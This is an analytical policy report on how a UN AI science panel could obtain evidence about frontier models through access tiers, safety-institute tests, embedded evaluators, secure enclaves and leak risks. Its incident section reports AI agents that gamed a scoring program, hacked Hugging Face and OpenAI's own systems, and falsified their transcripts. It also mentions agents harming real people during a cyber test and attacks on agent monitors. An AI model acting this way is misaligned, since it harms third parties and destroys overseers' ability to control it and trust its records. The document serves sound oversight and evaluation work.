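Technical support can make up for some of this. OpenAI and Anthropic have given both institutes several versions of their classifiers, along with the scores the classifiers produce, details of how the safeguards fit together, and lists of known weaknesses. The developers benefit because they can fix the problems the testers find.

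A public summary of test results is less certain. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that in August Congress began asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. A panel would currently find few new American test results to cite. The centre, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent head. Former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

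### How the UK lost access and regained it

On 2 June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI security. It directed agencies to write a voluntary framework under which developers can give the US government a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The White House finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

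American priority soon affected AISI's access to new models. In a letter published in September, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Kelly (2026), citing Politico, reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until American authorities had tested them.

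The administration then reversed the decision, according to a Telegraph story cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When Bloomberg asked him how durable the arrangement was, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

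If the United States can shut out a close ally, it can certainly shut out a UN panel whose members it voted against appointing. A bill introduced in Congress on 10 November might not help the panel either. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency, access to their most powerful models for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension. This access would produce a lot of evidence, but the NSA is unlikely to share it with a panel that has Chinese and Russian members.

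Testing by one reviewer after another would also take too long. If the US government used its full 30 days, AISI then took 20 working days (28 calendar days) and the panel took as long as AISI, the panel would finish 86 days after the first test began. Few developers would voluntarily hold back a model for nearly three months, so the reviews would have to overlap or the panel would have to test after release. A panel that reports yearly would lose very little by testing a month or two after release, as long as it still got the version without safeguards.

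### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues sort the possible terms into three levels, each including everything in the level before it. In the table, fine-tuning means further training on a small dataset, and a backdoor is a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves.

| Level | What the tester gets | What it can detect | What it costs the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Black-box | Queries to the model, with safeguards on or off; its written reasoning; basic facts about its training | Dangerous abilities and obvious weaknesses, but not reliably jailbreaks or backdoors | The lowest security risk, though staff have to support the test for at least 20 working days |
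| 2. Grey-box | Fine-tuning on the tester's own data; the probability of each possible next word; classifier responses; the methods of internal tests | Abilities that safety training has hidden; more accurate estimates of how often a behaviour occurs | Possible leaks of the model's design and of ways to bypass its safeguards |
| 3. White-box | Full view and control of the model's internal activity; complete internal test reports; a breakdown of the training data | Behaviour that questions and answers miss entirely, perhaps including deliberate underperformance | The highest security risk, including reconstruction of parts of the model; longer tests and more supervision |

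The authors suggest the first level for minor updates and the second for significantly more capable models. The third would suit the largest jumps in ability, or cases where the release decision depends on the results. They think developers could offer the second level today. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model, so the evidence for its benefits comes from models that anyone can download.

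Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who can only repeat the question needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the answer at least once. With the second level of access, she can see the model's probabilities, so she can feed it the dangerous answer and multiply the probabilities of each successive word. This gives her the figure of 1 in 10,000 in one pass. She would still need to sample, because the method covers only that exact wording and the model might express the same idea in many other ways.

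### What AISI found with the safeguards off

AISI's most striking recent result seems to have needed only the first level. On 1 December 2026, it reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had hardened against attack, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had spent five months building the network and expected it to withstand every model released in 2026.

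Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no passwords for the company's systems. AISI told it to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows machines, gave no further guidance, and had not planted a route for it to find. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, but took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

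Twelve successes in twelve attempts is strong evidence, though a model with a true success rate of 78% would do the same about one time in twenty. The conditions favoured the attacker in some ways. Nobody was defending the network during the test, one Windows protection was off, and a mistake in the router's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI considers the results a minimum, because better tools, a larger budget or human guidance might have improved them.

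According to Engadget, the public versions of the models have guardrails against cyberattacks that the tested versions lacked. An outsider who built a similar network would therefore mostly have measured how often the public versions refused to attack it. She could not have shown that the models were able to break in unaided, or that the newer one did so in about a third of the time the older one took.

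She could, however, wait for a downloadable model to catch up and test that model instead. AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Without anyone's permission, a panel could therefore learn roughly what closed models could do half a year ago, but not whether a particular company's safeguards work.

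Zero Energy required only queries to a model without safeguards, so a panel should probably request that kind of access before it asks to see a model's internal workings. Such tests are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence than GPT-6.2 Astra's successes, because a different set-up might have improved the older model's results. A panel would need deeper access to conclude that a model is safe than to conclude that it is dangerous.

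### Observer, author or tester

A panel could use an institute's access by watching its tests or by writing questions for the institute to run. It could also seek its own agreement with the developer and do the testing itself.

| Role | Speed | Skill | Computing | Exposure of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | As fast as the institute's own test | Enough to follow a test and read its records | None | May see working attacks and details of the model |
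| Author | Slow to prepare, quick to run | Knowledge of the subject and of test design | The institute's | Needs to see only the results |
| Tester | Slowest, because the panel would first have to build a team | A full team of engineers and security staff | Its own test systems, plus the cost of running the model | Holds everything the institute would hold |

An observer would be most useful as a check on the institute. She could tell the panel whether the public summary matched the results and whether the institute had admitted its mistakes. AISI disclosed the router problem itself, but another institute, under pressure from its government, might not. The role's main weakness is that the observer would have no say in what the institute tests. She would also read the full record of each attack, which could include new techniques like those the models devised in Zero Energy, so her notes would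 need strict protection.

Writing the questions would make better use of the panel's international membership. Members from 37 countries can ask whether a model's safeguards hold up in Swahili or Tamil, or whether it knows how to disrupt a type of power grid common in their region. Testers in London are less likely to think of these questions. Computing for tests like AISI's would be cheap, since 12 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost come to about $2,000. The five months of building presumably cost far more.

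The institute can play this role only if it is free to share the results. The developer should agree to that before the test, because afterwards it could consent to sharing only favourable results. The developer could also tell the panel whether its internal tests contradict the institute's findings. OpenAI has already given METR such a statement, according to Charnock and colleagues. The UN panel is also limited by its mandate to synthesise existing research. The institute might get round this limit by adopting the panel's questions as its own research and publishing the results, which the panel could then cite.

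AISI's experience is the best argument against having the panel test models. In August it reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people that was not part of their task. AISI had given the agents internet access to imitate an attacker's tools. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reassessed their design, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Most testing could resume around the start of October.

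NDTV Profit describes AISI as the best-funded government agency focused on regularly evaluating powerful models, and AISI also had help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A panel of forty part-time volunteers would be much more likely than AISI to have an accident and much less able to contain it. The panel would do best to write the questions and send one or two observers.

### Tests by several institutes

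A panel that worked through only one institute would lose its access whenever that institute did. Institutes have some experience of testing together. In 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. Each had its own arrangement with OpenAI, so neither had to pass secrets to a body the company hadn't approved.

The wider international network of safety institutes, which ten members launched in November 2024, began with models that were already available to download, so these exercises did not test whether a developer would trust ten governments with an unreleased model. In the first trial, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A later exercise, led by Singapore, tested two models in ten languages, and people still had to check an automated judge's grades.

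In joint tests, two institutes can get different scores from the same model if one allows more attempts or writes better prompts. The panel would have to set the number of attempts, the tools and the grading rules in advance. Otherwise a developer could dismiss the worst score as a fault in the method.

### Tests inside protected hardware

If an institute sends the panel's questions through a developer's API, the developer can read them and could train its next model to answer them well. If the developer hands over the weights instead, they could be stolen. Running the test in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor, could keep the questions secret from the developer and the weights secret from the institute. A panel could also use an enclave to analyze agents' logs.

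1. The developer and the panel agree on a testing program, and both inspect its code.
2. The enclave loads the program. The processor signs a statement of the program's fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip, and both sides check it.
3. The developer sends its weights and the panel its questions, both encrypted. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
4. The program puts the questions to the model, grades the answers and releases only the score.
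5. The processor signs a record of the score, with fingerprints of the program, the weights and the questions.

The record proves which weights the enclave tested, so a neutral party can check whether they match the released model's. Britain's Huawei examiners struggled to establish a similar match for the source code they reviewed.

If the panel sees only that a model answered 10% of the questions about pathogens correctly, it can't tell whether the model lacked the knowledge, refused to answer or deliberately did badly. Human testers can often tell by reading the model's written reasoning. The program should at least count refusals separately from wrong answers, and perhaps release a few answers after someone has checked them for hazards.

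The method works best for short questions with clear answers. Zero Energy needed a whole network of Windows machines, which would not fit inside an enclave. The model could stay inside and send its commands out to the network, but whoever ran the network would see everything the model did. The largest models also run on many processors at once, and every processor and the links between them would need protection. Researchers with physical access to such hardware have extracted its keys, so the machine should be in a neutral building rather than the developer's.

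A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing its secret inputs, avoids the need to trust the hardware. The developer first publishes a code that commits it to one set of weights without revealing them. It then runs the panel's questions and produces a proof that the answers came from those weights, which the panel can check on its own computer. But the developer usually runs the calculation itself, so it sees the questions. Producing a proof also takes far more computing than running the model. If it took 1,000 times as much, a median Zero Energy run by GPT-6.2 Astra would cost $168,000 instead of $168. To reduce the cost, the developer could commit to all its answers first and then prove only a random sample that the panel picked.

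## Relying on evaluators who work inside the companies

A panel can avoid handling secrets by relying on outside evaluators to whom a developer has already given access. They read the internal records and sign a public report, which the panel cites like any other research. The panel needs no data room, background checks or secrecy agreement of its own. The UN panel could work this way under its present mandate. With this approach, however, a panel doesn't choose the evaluators, their questions or the records they read.

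### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer could give independent evaluators much the same access to its systems, staff and documents as an employee has, usually in the developer's offices. Inspectors already work on site in banks, nuclear plants and meat plants.

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of an AI developer in March 2026. One of its staff members spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. An outsider who could only send questions to a model could not have tested those systems.

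Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators see whatever a senior safety researcher at the company could see. If evaluators ask for more, the developer should agree or give them a specific reason for refusing. Assessments should run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information on narrow grounds, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. The evaluators should keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affected their conclusions.

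The developer would get safeguards too. It could supervise the evaluators, keep them away from unrelated work, vet them, and require a waiting period before they take certain jobs. It could also limit what they take off site, which in practice gives it control of their notes unless the contract says otherwise. An evaluator who can't consult her notes after she leaves will struggle to defend her report if the developer disputes it.

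Under this scheme, serious concerns that a developer fails to address would go to its board or a similar body, and eventually to a government. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes sending full audit reports to a company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version. Neither proposal includes a science panel among the recipients, so a panel would have to work from the public version.

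Brundage and colleagues also define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much an auditor had to trust the company. At level 1, which they call the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Level 2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and an assessment of risks across the whole company. They recommend level 1 as a baseline for all advanced developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. At levels 3 and 4, which they consider not yet feasible, the auditor takes even less for granted, and at level 4 the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company.

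A panel could print the level beside each finding it cites. Bengio, the UN panel's co-chair, already knows the scheme because he is one of the paper's many co-authors, though that doesn't mean he endorses all of it.

### Six days at OpenAI

The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident led to an embedded investigation, and then to a UN brief that drew on that investigation. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Some of the tasks were impossible as set, and agents given one looked for ways to fool the scoring program. They found a channel for exchanging messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

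On 29 July OpenAI agreed terms with METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) was to answer seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI had asked for one of these questions, which was whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour.

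OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records that the investigators read were from the last week of that period. Several subjects were out of scope:

- the unauthorised message boards that agents had used in training since May
- the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July
- how the behaviour arose in training
- whether OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes were any good

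Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, said the investigation had covered only a small part of what happened and "arguably not even the most important parts", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. He thought the break-in at OpenAI probably mattered more for judging how severe the incident was.

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. The three investigators started with about 80 transcripts selected by OpenAI, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board. They did not have the full set of entries until late on the last day. They wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

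On their second visit, in early August, the investigators measured how much activity was missing from the transcripts by picking messages from the board at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Of 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face, they could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited the investigators back for two more days and gave them almost 1,200 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for agents that had used the board. They estimated that they ended up with a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board that week.

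A panel could ask for this test whenever a developer has two separate records of the same events. It catches an incomplete selection but won't catch a company that has doctored both records, which is probably less common.

The extra visits changed the findings, because the investigators did not learn until the third that agents had managed to falsify parts of their own transcripts. If they had published after the two days that OpenAI first offered, the report governments read would have lacked one of its most important facts.

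The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access METR thinks a thorough investigation needs. OpenAI provided some of that access.

| What METR wants | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the attackers, but not the research model behind the other 95%. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model |
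| Complete transcripts, or the test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Nothing, because training was out of scope |
| For the deepest investigations, experiments that remove parts of the training data | Nothing, for the same reason |

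The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol read them and write summaries, which came to well over a thousand pages. They could check only some of this work. Wijk told the newspaper that the model was "very credulous" and tended to adopt the reasoning of the agents it was reading about. Other copies of the model had joined the attack, so the investigators also couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

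### What OpenAI could change

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The investigators' private report to OpenAI included more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, on grounds of intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis and tone of some passages in response.

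The investigators wrote part of the first draft in OpenAI's offices. OpenAI promptly sent that draft and some supporting material to their outside accounts the morning after they left, but they still had to wait for the company they were investigating to send them their own work.

The published report opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. This is useful to a panel, which couldn't find it out for itself. The statement depends entirely on the investigators' judgement of what was important, but they had read the redacted passages and were free to complain.

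Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, doubts that protecting intellectual property requires such tight limits. She told the newspaper that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their secrets. When asked about the terms, OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company had invited the researchers in, supported publication and would use what it learned to improve future investigations.

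The investigators' 91-page report was published on 26 August and mostly covered one week. OpenAI published its own 37-page report the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's report covered the full two months in less depth. Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen it before publication, and their task did not include checking it.

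### From the logs to the UN panel's brief

Twenty-six days later, the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published an advance unedited version of its brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Its two main findings are that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can reliably keep agents under control, and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

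The announcement mentions no private logs, interviews at OpenAI or access to the models, and the panel has no rules for receiving such material, so the panel almost certainly worked from published accounts. This put it several steps away from the evidence, and some detail was lost at each step.

The first loss of detail came in the investigators' own summary, before the panel was involved. The investigators had AI agents sort the apparent motives of 100 attackers. Of these, 97 seemed to want information about the scoring program, and 89 seemed to want solutions or other agents' records. A second pass, which looked for each attacker's main motive, gave about 60% for the scoring program and 30% for solutions or records. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and they thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. In their list of main findings, they wrote that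 the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". The word "seemed" is fair, but it doesn't show people who read only the summary how uncertain the labels were.

Concealment is a more serious example. Wijk and colleagues found falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small-scale tests. The agents wrongly believed that the scoring program would read the transcripts and fail them for cheating. They often reasoned about getting past automated checks, but only rarely and weakly about hiding from people. The panel wrote in its brief, as quoted by Common Dreams, that the agents cheated on an evaluation and went "to extreme lengths to conceal the evidence". That wording is defensible, given how hard the agents worked at it. But a minister who reads only that sentence will probably picture agents hiding from OpenAI's staff, which would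 be a much stronger warning about loss of control than agents trying to fool a grading program.

Something similar happened to the agents' "sacrifices", which the panel described as a willing risk for the benefit of the group. One agent, weighing whether to give up its own attempt, had written, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent with an impossible task had little to lose. Wijk and colleagues printed that line along with others that sound more generous. The panel's sentence, at least as its critics quote it, leaves out the agent's reasoning and describes only the generosity.

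The panel also combined evidence that outsiders had examined with evidence they hadn't. It wrote that the incident exposed failures in "network isolation, credential handling, monitoring, and response". The investigators' account supports the first two reasonably well, since they traced how the agents reached one another and used stolen credentials. But they had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident, so the panel presumably relied on the companies' own accounts for monitoring and response. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the company engaged advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Their review provides some check, but OpenAI chose the advisers and published the result itself.

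### A dispute that the published evidence can't settle

Tucker and colleagues objected that the panel, in its brief, read motives into the agents' messages. The panel had anticipated this objection and explained in a note that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour. Tucker and colleagues replied that the panel didn't stick to its own rule, for instance when it compared the agents' reasoning to motivated reasoning in people. They made the same complaint about METR's report.

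They also argued that nothing in the system had malfunctioned. In their view, OpenAI was at fault because it gave its agents a fixed goal and no legitimate way to reach it, which made harmful shortcuts the logical result.

The investigators' report partly supports them. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way, and Wijk and colleagues think these impossible tasks drove the agents to look for ways to cheat. But the instructions told the agents to use only the intended method, and many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, then did it anyway. The panel can call that misalignment without a theory of what the agents wanted, because the mismatch between the instructions and the behaviour is documented.

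It is harder to say whether OpenAI's training made the agents behave this way. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to work with other agents in certain cases. If so, they may have treated messages on the board as legitimate instructions, which would make the incident look more like a training mistake than a conspiracy. Wijk and colleagues couldn't follow this up because they had agreed not to investigate the training. The panel and its critics were therefore disputing the cause of the incident based on a report that hadn't examined one of the possible causes.

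### The pledges of September 2026

In September Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, whom he considers key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. Sam Altman then committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues describe only Anthropic's commitment as an ongoing arrangement. They report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, which falls short of a commitment.

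The two assessments already completed, at Anthropic and OpenAI, were short and narrow, and both came before these pledges. A unilateral pledge leaves the company free to decide who comes in, what they see and when they leave, so the contracts that follow will matter more than the pledges themselves.

An ongoing arrangement would help a panel most after an incident. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on terms 16 days after the last significant attack on Hugging Face, and they did not assemble a nearly complete set of records until mid-August. Evaluators already working inside the company, with agreed access and some knowledge of its systems, could have asked for the right records in the first week. They could also have examined the weeks before and after the attack, unless their contract excluded those periods.

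Quarterly reports would suit a panel that reports once a year, because the panel could see whether a developer had fixed a problem or only promised to. A single visit can't show that, and its findings go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. A panel that cites a nine-month-old assessment should check whether the company still uses the system the evaluators examined.

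### How much the evaluators depend on the company

The main advantage of this design is that very few people see the secrets. At OpenAI, three outsiders read the transcripts, and no panel member had to. A developer that would never open its logs to the whole panel may well open them to three people it knows. The evaluators also have technical skills and time that most panel members lack.

These evaluators also need the company's goodwill, and Wijk and colleagues were unusually frank about this in a footnote. They wrote that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with developers, and that concern that their report might discourage companies from inviting researchers in after future incidents affected judgement calls in the drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but a panel can't tell what they would have written differently if they hadn't expected to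 deal with the company again.

Money was less of a problem in this case because METR, following its usual policy, took no payment from OpenAI. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, which the investigators used for the analysis. OpenAI also raised their processing limit from 40 million tokens (words or parts of words) a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. The investigators were grateful for this, but it meant that the company controlled how fast they could work.

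An evaluator that charges for its work has a stronger reason to be lenient, because a disappointed client can hire someone else next time. Brundage and colleagues propose several remedies:

- disclosure of every financial tie between auditor and company
- standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor
- waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, in either direction
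- new ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit
- an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies

Several of the paper's co-authors work for METR or Apollo Research, which might do such audits. These co-authors know the work well, but their employers would benefit from more audits.

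None of these remedies would give a panel a say in what the evaluators investigate. That may be the easiest problem to fix, because the seven questions at OpenAI were negotiable and the company added one. If a panel had sent the evaluators its questions before they agreed on the scope, it could have asked them to cover monitoring and response. A developer might refuse such a request, but the evaluators could then report the refusal, and the panel would know which of its conclusions no outsider had checked.

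The evaluators could also read the panel's draft before publication and point out sentences that claim more than the evidence supports. The contract should explicitly allow this, so that they don't need the developer's permission for each answer. Wijk and colleagues could have commented on the passages about concealment and sacrifice without revealing anything confidential, because the missing qualifications are in their published report.

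## Espionage and leaks when a panel is multinational

The three outsiders who read OpenAI's transcripts came from two American nonprofits. If an international panel read such evidence itself, some of its readers would come from countries that spy on one another. A developer would have to worry about foreign intelligence services as well as rivals, and its government might block access even if the company agreed.

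### What could leak and who would want it

| Secret | Who would want it | Access that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | States and companies that want the model without paying to train it | A copy on the tester's own machines, but not ordinary queries through an API |
| Training methods | Rival developers and states with their own AI programmes | Source code, training records, conversations with engineers |
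| Security layouts | Anyone planning to steal the weights | Work inside the company, such as METR's attack on Anthropic's monitoring systems |
| Unreleased results | Investors, journalists, rivals, governments | Data rooms, interviews, draft reports |
| Ways past safeguards | Criminals and state hackers | Fine-tuning, access to the classifiers, collections of jailbreaks |

The weights are probably the most valuable item in the table, because whoever has them can run the model without its safeguards. They are also the easiest item for a panel to avoid holding, since it could answer nearly all its questions without its own copy. The weights of a large model are far too large for anyone to memorise or write down.

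Training methods are harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, notes that they can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. According to the report, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival two years behind that learned all the missing methods would need only an eighth as much computing as before to reach the same performance.

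An evaluator could also misuse the access without leaking anything. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who gets help with a cyberattack from a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. One safeguard they suggest is an account that expires automatically.

### Theft, pressure, carelessness and deliberate disclosure

A state can steal from a panel without any member's help, by breaking into its secretariat's computers or a laptop in a hotel room. In 2019 hackers got into dozens of UN servers in Geneva and Vienna, and the public learned of it only when The New Humanitarian reported the breach in January 2020. A panel's best protection against theft is to store very little confidential material.

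An intelligence service can pressure an unwilling expert by threatening her job or family, and some states can also invoke the law. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, for example, requires citizens to assist state intelligence work. UN immunity may protect the expert from a lawsuit, but it does not protect her family at home. It would help if she could report an approach confidentially without losing her place on the panel, and if she could truthfully say that she had seen only one part of the file.

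Carelessness is probably the most common problem. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated it as highly feasible for every class of attacker to spy through human contacts or exploit weaknesses in an organisation's staff and procedures. Casual conversations and conference talks were among the main risks. Panel members are mostly researchers, who spend much of their working time in such conversations. Even silence can disclose information, since a panel member who has read confidential material and goes quiet when a colleague mentions a technique may have confirmed that it works.

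Finally, a member may leak information deliberately, for money or because she thinks the public ought to know. A secrecy agreement with exceptions for imminent danger and for dissent removes some of the reason to leak on principle. Background checks might identify a member with large debts, but not one who would leak on principle, and encryption doesn't stop members from repeating what they have read.

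### Nationality

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists a country for each of its 40 members. Two are from the United States (Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer), two from China (Haitao Song and Jian Wang), one from Russia (Andrei Neznamov) and one from Iran (Hoda Heidari). All serve in a personal capacity.

None of this is evidence that a member would betray a secret. Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, who did enormous damage to American intelligence by selling secrets to Moscow, were both Americans. The list also reflects members' ties to countries only roughly. Heidari has taught at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and the co-chair Maria Ressa, listed under the Philippines, is also an American citizen.

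Governments may still restrict access by nationality. A state usually has more power over its own citizens than over foreigners, so a rival country may find it easier to coerce an honest expert who is its citizen. Nationality is also quicker to check than character. Officials may favor restrictions because they could lose their jobs for admitting a spy but will probably face no consequences for turning away an honest scholar.

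A Chinese developer would have the same worry about the two American members, and could cite the history of UN inspections in Iraq to support it.

### What a smaller group does to the risk

In the comparison of large and small reading groups, each reader had an independent 1% chance of leaking, so at least one leak was about 33% likely with 40 readers and 5% likely with five. The comparison didn't specify a time period. If the risk is 1% per year, five readers who serve a three-year term have a 14% chance of at least one leak.

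In practice, some panel members are more likely to leak than others. Suppose one of the 40 has a 20.5% chance of leaking and the others have 0.5% each, so the average is still 1%. The chance of a leak from the whole panel hardly changes, at 35%. For a group of five, it is 22% if the group includes the risky person and 2.5% if not. Choosing the right five therefore matters as much as having only five. But nobody knows who the risky person is, and a foreign intelligence service will be looking for that person too.

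The risks are also not independent. If all readers keep their notes on one server, a single break-in exposes everyone's notes. If that server has a 5% chance of a break-in, the total risk is 36% with 40 readers and almost 10% with five. Cutting the number of readers can't bring the total below 5% while the server stays in use.

The same arithmetic applies to the developer's own employees. If 500 of them know a training method and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is more than 99%. Either employees are much more reliable than that or the method has already leaked. An advocate of access could fairly argue that five more readers add little to a risk the company already accepts. The company could reply that it can monitor and dismiss its staff, but not a UN expert.

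### When showing something counts as exporting it

Under American rules administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* calls this a "deemed export". Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, it is enough to let the person see an item that reveals the technology or to discuss the technology with them.

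An engineer in San Francisco who shows controlled source code to a visiting panel member needs a licence if exporting the code to the visitor's country of citizenship would require one. Moving the meeting to Geneva doesn't remove this requirement, because the rule also covers conversations abroad. The University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* notes an exception for permanent residents of the United States and certain protected persons, such as refugees, so two panel members with the same citizenship could have different rights to see the same code.

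This applies to an AI model only if the model is controlled, and which models are controlled has changed repeatedly. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, formally removed the entry for model weights from the control list, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule mainly concerns chips and the data centres that rent them out.

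So American rules no longer contain a standing control written specifically for model weights, but a developer still can't safely show a panel whatever it likes. Other technology in the same files may be controlled, such as details of advanced chips. BIS can also tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026.

China could create the same difficulty for its developers. Its Export Control Law of 2020 covers controlled items that Chinese citizens or companies provide to foreigners.

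### The order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company about the models. He required a licence before Anthropic gave either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Abdulla (2026) reported in *UN panel warns no guarantee AI stays under human control*, for the Kurdish outlet Rudaw, that the order covered Anthropic's own non-American employees.

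Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic believed the reason was a jailbreak of Fable 5. It considered the jailbreak narrow and a poor reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

The government withdrew the controls in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards and worked with federal agencies.

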